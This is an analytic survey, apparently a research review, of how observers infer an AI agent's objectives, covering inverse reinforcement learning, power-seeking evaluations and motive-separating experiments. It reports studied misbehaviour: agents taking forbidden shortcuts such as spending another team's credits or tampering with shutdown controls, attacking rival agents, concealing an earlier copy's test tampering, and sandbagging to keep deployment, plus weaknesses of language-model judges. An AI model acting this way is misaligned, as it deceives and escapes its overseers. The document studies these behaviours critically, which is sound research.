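If several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, the observer can try to tell them apart by watching the agent in another. Amin and Singh showed that this is very effective when the observer can design the environments. Their method first finds the states that the agent likes most and least, by letting it choose between pairs of states and eliminating half the candidates each time. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the observer can place each state on a scale from worst to best. The agent makes these choices in all the states in parallel, so for 100 states the method needs only about 20 environments to estimate every reward to within 1% of the scale.

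The method requires an agent that maximises expected reward and an observer who sees its choice in every state and has complete control over where each action leads. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also studied an observer who can only make mazes by building walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point, and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. When the observer can use a series of mazes, they propose choosing each maze to be the one that is sure to eliminate the most remaining reward functions, and they prove that this is close to the best possible strategy.

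Changing the agent's patience can also help. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with the original reward function would still settle in the vault. An agent with the shaped rewards would lose a total of 10 points by staying there but only 4 points, once, by leaving, so it would move to the hall and stay there. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general result of this kind for agents that choose with some randomness, much as the softmax rule describes. The observer can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, by watching the agent under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

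Observing the agent in more environments also helps when its beliefs are unknown. Bellot and colleagues show that their bounds tighten if the agent has learned the effects of its actions in several environments and the observer has data from all of them. But an observer can't use new environments to distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward function. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is rational.

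When the observer can't choose the environments, they can report a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Suppose the observer of the two rooms initially thinks that each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After watching the agent settle in the vault, the observer is certain that the vault's reward is at least as high as the hall's, but only 25% sure that it is higher by more than 0.5. This shows the observer's uncertainty, which reporting rewards of 1 and 0 would hide. However, the 25% comes entirely from the starting assumption, and watching the agent for longer in the same two rooms would not change it.

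### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have recently applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In three studies, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write texts that score higher on a known reward function. They then tried to recover this function, which served as the ground truth, by comparing the trained model's texts with the original model's texts for the same prompts. In all three studies, they treated each text as a single choice, so they didn't have to account for patience or planning over many steps.

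#### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts without toxic language. The ground truth was the score from a toxicity classifier. They assume that the reward for a text $o$ is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of numbers that represents the text inside the language model, and $\theta$ holds the weights to infer. If $o^+$ is the trained model's text and $o^-$ the original model's, the probability of preferring $o^+$ is

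$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}}$$

This is the softmax choice rule for two options, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Bayesian inference then gives an approximate probability distribution over the weights.

The inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic texts, with average scores 1.3 standard deviations apart for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The method did less well when the researchers trained the same two models to be helpful, using a helpfulness model's score as the ground truth. In that test, the inferred reward favoured the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

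The most convincing test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues had split the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. When trained on the reward from the first round, the model learned to score well by writing repetitive or broken text. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

They also report that the distribution over the weights narrowed with each round, and take this as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But more data usually narrows such a distribution even if the assumed form of the reward is wrong. A narrow distribution shows only that few weighted sums of these numbers fit the data. Reward functions of other forms may fit just as well.

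Another of their checks found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. This is less impressive than it looks, because a weighted sum with uncertain weights almost automatically has large uncertainty when its inputs are unusually large.

#### Learning from failures

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to "failures", the pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They used models with 135 to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs of texts per model family, again with a toxicity classifier as the ground truth.

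The table gives results for Pythia-410M using maximum entropy, a standard method, and two versions of it that emphasise failures. F1 and AUC measure how well the inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic texts. The reward error (STARC) is the distance between the inferred and true rewards after removing differences in scale and starting point. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Reward error |
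|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels is the best classifier but has the highest reward error of the three. (Patel and colleagues write that it had the lowest error, which contradicts their own results.) An inferred reward can therefore classify texts well and still match the true one poorly. The version with the lowest error needs the true labels, which nobody would have for a model with an unknown objective.

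Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer reward functions that fit. But a smaller set is not necessarily closer to the truth. The trained model sometimes writes the more toxic text of a pair. The true reward function then ranks that pair the "wrong" way round, so a strict requirement on the pair would exclude the true reward function.

Emphasising failures when inferring the reward helped in practice. When a small model, SmolLM2-360M, was retrained with a reward inferred this way, about 6% of its texts were toxic, compared with 9% with a standard inferred reward and 4% with the true one.

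#### IR³

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked with Llama-2-7B and used five existing reward models as the ground truth, one at a time. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ the trained one and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

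for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$. An answer that training made more likely must have a high reward compared with other answers to the same prompt. The term $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, so the models' behaviour doesn't show whether answers to one prompt earn more than answers to another. The formula also shows that comparing a model before and after training reveals only what the training changed. If the original model already had some objective and training left its behaviour alone, the inferred reward would be the same for every answer to a prompt.

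To estimate $R$, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the trained model's answer from four answers by the original model. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the maximum.) The scores and the true rewards ranked two answers in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases.

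Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original model on the inferred reward. This raised its average true reward from 2.15 to 4.41, which is 94% of the gain from training on the true reward (2.15 to 4.55). They acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains how training changed the model.

They then used the inferred reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. They split the reward into interpretable features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known hacked answers. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, these features included restating points, adding needless caveats and padding lists. A score based on these features detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.88, versus 0.79 for a simpler rule designed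 for this kind of hacking. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, so it is less useful for finding unintended objectives that nobody has thought to look for.

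## When does gathering resources show that an agent wants them?

One unintended objective researchers have looked for is the pursuit of resources, such as money, computing power or control over other systems. This objective is hard to infer because resources are useful for almost any aim. An agent wants a final goal (or terminal goal) for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. Treasure was a final goal for Starace and Soule's wealth-seeking agents because the prompt made it one. An agent that buys computing time may want it only to finish a calculation.

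*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

They show that a common way of learning rewards from choices mistakes means for ends. The method compares short stretches of behaviour and assumes that people judge a stretch only by the rewards within it. In their model of how people choose, the appeal of a stretch also depends on where it leads:

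$$\text{appeal} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r(s_t)$ is the reward in state $s_t$, and $V(s_T)$ is the value of the last state, meaning the further reward the chooser expects from there. If each stretch is a single step from the same starting state, the method infers rewards equal to $V$ plus a constant. Suppose a key gives no reward itself but opens a room with an idol whose reward is 10. The method will infer that the key is almost as rewarding as the idol. Marklund and colleagues write about assistants that learn people's goals, but an observer who used the method on an AI agent would make the same mistake.

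Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different agents will want the same resources. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces it to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-protection as a "drive" of goal-directed systems, and to Nick Bostrom, who developed it in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims: that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An observer therefore has to measure how often agents gather resources, and can't infer it from how useful those resources are.

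### How much an observation of gathering tells

Suppose 10% of agents want resources as an end and gather them 95% of the time. The other 90% gather them 60% of the time as a means to something else. After seeing an agent gather resources, the probability that it wants them as an end is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 0.15$$

Seeing the agent gather resources raises the probability that it wants them only from 10% to 15%, because agents usually gather resources whether or not they want them. Seeing the agent gather again may add very little, since its task may need money every day.

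Now suppose the agent has finished its task, and that after finishing, agents that want resources as an end keep gathering them 90% of the time, while other agents do so 5% of the time. The probability that this agent wants resources as an end rises from 15% to 76% if it keeps gathering, and falls to 2% if it stops. The 76% depends heavily on the 5% assumption. If other agents keep gathering 30% of the time, perhaps because they expect another task, the probability rises only to 35%.

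*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that gathered more keys than it could use. The researchers trained it in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. At least as a description of its behaviour, the agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and not only as a means of opening chests.

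Nobody could have told from the training mazes whether an agent wanted keys for their own sake or only to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a maze "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. In the paper's version of the game, mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests come close to this, while most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests separate the two goals. With standard training, agents kept putting too much effort into keys unless about 10% of the training mazes were the kind with more keys than chests.

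*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with shields, which protect an agent from monsters while it collects apples. In long episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for the agent to experience a world without monsters, almost removed the difference.

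### Counting what goes beyond the task

It can be hard to say how much access or computing power a language model agent needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Its agents administer a Linux computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no outside harm. One task is to create a user account that can only read log files. An agent that also gives itself unlimited access that needs no password has gone beyond the task.

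Seven models each did 400 tasks, in runs of ten, with up to 25 turns per task. Depending on the condition, the agent was told that it would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of the tests, that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither (the baseline). A language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each record and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.82%).

| Model | Tasks flagged, of 400 | Corrected rate |
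|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0 | 0.00% |

The rate was 2.00% in the baseline (14 of 700 tasks), 1.00% with only the threat (7 of 700), and 2.14% both with only the warning and with the two messages together (15 of 700 each). These are too few cases to show that either message made a difference.

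Most of this behaviour was not resource gathering. The judge also scored each task from 0 to 1 on five kinds of power-seeking. The average score was 0.0238 for unauthorised changes to the environment and 0.0087 for acquiring resources.

### Errors of language model judges

Two human reviewers checked all 51 flagged tasks and rejected 11, so about a fifth of the judge's alarms were false. The other 40 are 1.43% of all tasks. To correct the rate for each model, Azarm and colleagues used the formula

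$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, $q_0$ is the share of harmless tasks that it correctly passed (0.996) and $q_1$ is the share of real cases that it caught (assumed to be 1). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this turns 6% into about 5.6%.

The formula assumes that the judge has the same false-alarm rate for every model, which is doubtful here. Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented work for itself. In one run it repaired some scripts, as instructed, then analysed log files and wrote a report that nobody had requested. It could see the names of later tasks in the queue and seems to have guessed what they involved. The judge flagged this as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues think such behaviour was hallucination and that counting it separately would have lowered the model's score. The reviewers had checked every flagged task,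 so counting the confirmed cases for each model would have been better than using the formula.

The judge may also have missed cases. The reviewers found no power-seeking in a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks. They then read more, though the paper doesn't give the number, and assumed that all 2,749 were harmless. The random sample is weak support for this. If the judge had missed cases in 5.7% of the unflagged tasks, such a sample would still contain none about 5% of the time. That rate would mean roughly 157 missed cases, nearly four times the number confirmed.

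In a separate check, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can detect blatant cases, but not that it would detect subtle ones. The judge was also the same model as the agent, so it might miss the same things. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in their simulated community, where GPT-4o ran the agents and GPT-5 labelled their behaviour. They treat the labels as descriptions of interaction patterns, not as the truth about what the agents intended.

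A judge's scores can be ambiguous even when it reads the record correctly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies successive training stages of the OLMo-3 model, has its judge give one number from 0 to 1, with values in between for "partial, subtle, or ambiguous cases". A score of 0.5 could mean that the behaviour was mild or that the judge was unsure, so an average of such scores does not show how often the behaviour occurred. The SysAdmin judge gave 0.5 for self-preservation to a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 considered repairing earlier tasks to get above the 70% threshold but, according to the judge, did not act on the idea.

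### Making the resource useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids most of these problems by scoring agents from the final state of the environment, such as whether credits have moved between accounts. It also varies how useful the resource is. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to keep a team's cloud services running when the team is short of credits. The agent can follow the official route of scaling the services down and requesting an extension, or take the shortcut of using another team's credits without the finance department's approval. Two other tasks offer a more powerful computing account or a restricted reserve of tokens. In the remaining four, the shortcut is to tamper with maintenance or shutdown controls, or to leave hidden notes for future sessions.

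They tested ten models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.6. Each model did every task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
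| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and a threat to existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two conditions with a permitted shortcut are the most informative about final goals. An agent that wants credits or control as an end should take them whenever the rules allow it, whether or not they help with the task. The agents took them in 17 runs when the shortcut helped and in only one when it didn't, so they mostly treated credits and control as a means to completing the task.

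The amounts also suggest that the agents wanted credits only as a means to finish the task. In one run with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 scaled down the services, found that it was still 500 credits short, and took exactly 500 from the other team. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have had reason to take more. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

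The 5.1% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The 5.1% also includes the 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so it is not the rate at which agents broke rules.

Scoring from the environment can also go wrong. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the 86 cases, and concluded that three cases were doubtful. In two of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official route, and the detector seems to have misclassified a command that reads a file as one that changes it. In 74 of the other 83 cases, the agent had tried the official route first, which again suggests that it was trying to finish the task.

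A follow-up experiment repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on three tasks. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder in the prompt to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, or an approved way for the agents to record that they were blocked. A strong desire for the resource itself would not explain why a way to record obstacles made such a difference.

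### When the resource keeps the agent alive

Separating means from ends is much harder if an agent dies without the resource. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. Each energy source provides 50 units, and producing offspring takes 150. Agents can share energy, or kill one another to take it. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it does include the rule that agents die if they run out of energy.

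In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per setting.

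An attack could come from a desire for energy, a desire to stay alive, or any plan that requires the agent to be alive later. The model may also attack because it expects a character in a story about starvation to do so. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They take this as a sign that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, but the rate could also fall if the model were playing whatever role the prompt suggests. With six trials per setting, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

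Another experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. When they had to cross poison to fetch a treasure as instructed, GPT-4o's compliance rate fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. But the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon". An agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse to go if it expected to die before reaching it.

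The most useful evidence about accumulation comes from agents that already had plenty. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini's agents settled down once they had abundant energy and the population limit stopped them from reproducing. GPT-4o's agents kept moving, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a drive to explore. In a sample record, an agent with 343 units of energy and ten energy sources in view chose to stay put. The nearest sources were two moves away, and reaching one would have used 4 units and gained 50. An agent that wanted energy without limit would have collected some.

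### From a rate to an objective

The rates from these studies apply to particular models under particular conditions. Developers have since released newer models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of any of the three studies on them. The rates also can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in both SysAdmin and *Instrumental Choices*, had a corrected rate of about 1% in one and 0% in the other, but the two studies counted different behaviours.

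Nor does a rate of 5.1% mean that 5.1% of agents want resources. The behaviour becomes evidence of an objective only if other explanations predict something different. *Instrumental Choices* allows some of these comparisons:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the resource or control as an end | It takes a permitted shortcut even if it is useless | 1 |
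| The agent uses the shortcut to finish its task | It takes the shortcut more often when it is useful, or when nothing else works | From 1 to 17; from 4 to 37 |
| The agent is unsure what the rules allow | It takes the shortcut more often when the rules are vague | From 4 to 14 |

The last two explanations are compatible, and both have some support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (2026) also studied how the environment affects such behaviour.

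SysAdmin has no condition in which extra access is useless, so its 40 confirmed cases are harder to interpret. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have a reason to seek it on easy tasks too. The difference therefore looks more like agents trying whatever might work, or becoming confused, when a task goes badly. But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag.

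## Which experiments separate motives that produce the same actions?

Two motives that produce the same actions in one situation can produce different actions in another. To separate them, an experimenter looks for a change after which the two motives would lead to different actions, makes only that change, and compares the agent's behaviour before and after. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this when they made a permitted shortcut useless and found that agents almost stopped taking it.

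Suppose an agent picks up a golden idol, and the observer can't tell whether it wants wealth or is curious, because agents of both kinds take the idol 80% of the time. The observer replaces the idol with a brass copy, clearly labelled as worthless. If wealth-seeking agents take the copy 10% of the time and curious ones 70%, an agent that takes it is seven times as likely to be curious as wealth-seeking, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. The copy has to weigh the same as the original. If it were lighter, an agent that had left the idol because of its weight might now take the copy, and the observer wouldn't know whether the change in value or in weight had affected its choice.

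Behavioural experiments can separate two motives only if they lead to different behaviour in some situation, so they can't distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward function.

### Varying twelve features of a situation

*Propensity Inference*, the study from the UK AI Security Institute, used this method on a large scale. The researchers built 11 environments in which a language model could do something people would disapprove of, which the researchers call unsanctioned behaviour. In one, a user asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it. In another, an assistant that selects important messages for a chief executive can leave out one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

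They varied 12 features, or "factors", of these environments. Six are "strategic", meaning they affect whether the unsanctioned action would serve the AI's ends.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI has a stated goal | Instructions not to do things people would disapprove of |
| Whether its goals conflict with people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
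| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The researchers chose the setting of each factor at random and independently of the others, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic model:

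$$P(\text{unsanctioned}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1+\dots+c_{12})}}$$

Here $b$ is the baseline for a given model and environment, and $c_i$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called an odds ratio.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. A conflict of goals with an odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the rate to 7.3%. If the model already misbehaved half the time, the same odds ratio would raise the rate to 60%. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate, which is accurate only when the behaviour is rare.

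The four factors with the largest effects were giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict with people's goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time.

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the statistical model's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 points if they are added first and 50 if they are added second. The average is 55, so their share of the total is 55%. In the actual data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and it was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 AI models with enough data. More capable models did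 not have a clearly higher or lower share, though there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to goal conflict.

The even split is hard to interpret because, as UK AISI acknowledges, other factors might have produced a different split. The effects of individual factors are more informative. The factor most relevant to motives is whether the unsanctioned action would work, since an agent that hides a message to prevent a decision has no reason to hide it if the decision will go ahead anyway. This factor had only a small effect, which the researchers take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But the researchers often described the conflicts and threats over several paragraphs and presented this factor more subtly, so the models may not have noticed it.

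Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on three Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of the chip-purchase environment. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the matter was urgent, though the researchers think a cautious assistant might do the same.

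### Circular analysis

In the first versions of these environments, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers select a case because it shows an effect and then use the same case to explain the effect.

Suppose researchers write 20 versions of a scenario in which an AI faces a threat, and the AI misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, with or without the threat. They run each version 20 times and keep the one with the most misbehaviour, which will most likely have three cases, or 15%. When they remove the threat and run that version again, they should expect about 5%, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

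Running each version more often would solve this problem, but not the one that arises when researchers adjust a scenario's wording until a model misbehaves. The behaviour may then depend on an accidental combination of details, so almost any later edit could reduce it, whatever the model's motive.

To limit both problems, *Propensity Inference* tested its changes on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, so the changes didn't favour scenarios with a threat over scenarios without one. This makes the comparison between factors more trustworthy, but the environments were still adjusted to produce misbehaviour, and the results may not apply to ordinary use. Some models also wrote that they thought they were being tested.

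### Investigating a single action

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) studied a few cases in more depth, to practise for a situation in which an AI company catches an agent sabotaging the code that monitors it and has to find out whether the agent was scheming or confused. They first checked that the agent was responding to the part of the situation they suspected. Then they read the model's written reasoning for possible motives and tested each one by editing the prompt or the files.

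The environment matters as much as the edits. In a companion article, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw five design principles from building more than 20 environments, and describe six of them in detail:

- The behaviour should have several plausible explanations, or none that is obvious.
- It should not be what the model's training would lead anyone to expect.
- The instructions should have only one reasonable interpretation.
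- Nothing in the environment should push the model towards the behaviour.
- The situation should be realistic.

#### The funding email

In one environment, a company asks an agent to improve an email to investors. The agent finds a legal review showing that the company's main client, a security agency in Myanmar, uses the company's product to monitor ethnic minorities. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. It never made such a disclosure when the review contained nothing worrying.

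The agent might disclose because it objects to the surveillance, worries about the law, or wants to protect the investors. Singh and Kroiz edited the files to remove these reasons one at a time. When the product tracked vehicles instead of people, disclosure fell to 35%. Adding a statement that investors faced no financial risk reduced it to 54%, and adding one that the business was lawful reduced it to 56%. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

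They also changed who would receive the email. The agent disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, but to a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. An agent that only wanted to stop the surveillance should have been keen to tell the reporter and the regulator. Singh and Kroiz conclude that it disclosed mainly to people who could lose money by not knowing, although the surveillance of people was the largest single reason for its concern.

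An observer who relied on the agent's own explanations would have reached different conclusions depending on the question. When the agent had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every case and ethics in 84%, yet removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. When asked to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first.

Testing one reason at a time can also miss its effect when other reasons are still present. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59% in the original environment, a difference that could be chance. After Singh and Kroiz had removed several other reasons, the same move reduced it from 19% to 3%. The move multiplied the odds of disclosure by 0.77 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The logistic model in *Propensity Inference* gives each factor a single odds ratio, so it would average over a difference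 like this.

#### A model that covered for its earlier self

In another environment, an agent takes a simple maths test and has to report anything suspicious. It finds a note in which a supposed earlier copy of itself explains that it swapped in easy questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in weapons. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, concealed this in 46.9% of runs, apparently because it objected to weapons on ethical grounds.

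If so, R1 should also have covered for someone else with the same objection. But when the note came from a whistleblowing developer, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. For other models, the same change at most halved the rate. R1 expressed doubt about the notes roughly as often in both versions, so the difference wasn't simply due to greater trust in its own notes. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model and should therefore be consistent.

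Singh and Kroiz conclude that R1 mainly wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. However, another of their tests shows that consistency wasn't enough either:

| Who tampered with the test | Reason | Runs in which R1 concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy of R1 | To prevent use in weapons | 46.9% |
| Developer | To prevent use in weapons | 7.4% |
| Earlier copy of R1 | For fun | 1 of 86 |

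R1 rarely concealed the tampering unless an earlier copy had done it for what looked like a good reason. The environment also seems to break the fourth design principle. The note describes what the earlier copy did and why, so R1 may have been following a suggestion.

#### Self-preservation or confusion?

R1 also seemed to protect itself in an arithmetic test. According to a file, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. The obvious explanation is that it scored low to keep its knowledge or be deployed.

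When Kroiz and Singh read R1's reasoning, they found that R1 often quoted a sentence from the prompt, "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and concluded that the user wanted a low score. To remove this confusion, they made two edited versions that left out the sentence and lengthened the file. One also marked the passage about consequences as for developers only, and the other moved it to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%.

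Kroiz and Singh then tried the edits on OpenAI's o3, which other researchers had reported was deliberately underperforming in a similar test. o3's rate of underperformance fell from 31.6% to zero, and they concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models.

A researcher involved in the earlier o3 experiments objected in the online comments. Those experiments had varied the consequences of a high score, and o3 underperformed only when it stood to lose its deployment or its knowledge. One author replied that confusion could also explain this pattern, because only those consequences seemed to conflict with the sentence about deployment. The researcher then produced results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs for each combination. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed to avoid losing deployment or knowledge, but not for unrelated consequences.

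The author accepted that this answered the objection and that the conclusion about o3 had been too strong. The author and the critic still disagreed about how much the edits showed. The critic argued that some edit can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, so an innocent explanation will usually be available. The author replied that these edits targeted confusion, and that the team had developed them on R1 and tried them only once on o3.

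The critic's experiment, which varies the consequences, is the better test of motive, because a model that has misread its instructions should act the same whether or not the threatened loss is its own. Marking a passage as one that models should ignore may clear up confusion, but it may also stop an obedient model from acting on a wish to be deployed. Nobody in the discussion reported the critic's test for R1, so the case for confusion is less complete than the fall from 60% to 4% suggests.

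### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its users want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

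In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated motives that produce the same actions by changing models' beliefs about what the grader prefers. They trained the models further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat the new belief as fact. They chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and choose what they think the tester wants to see.

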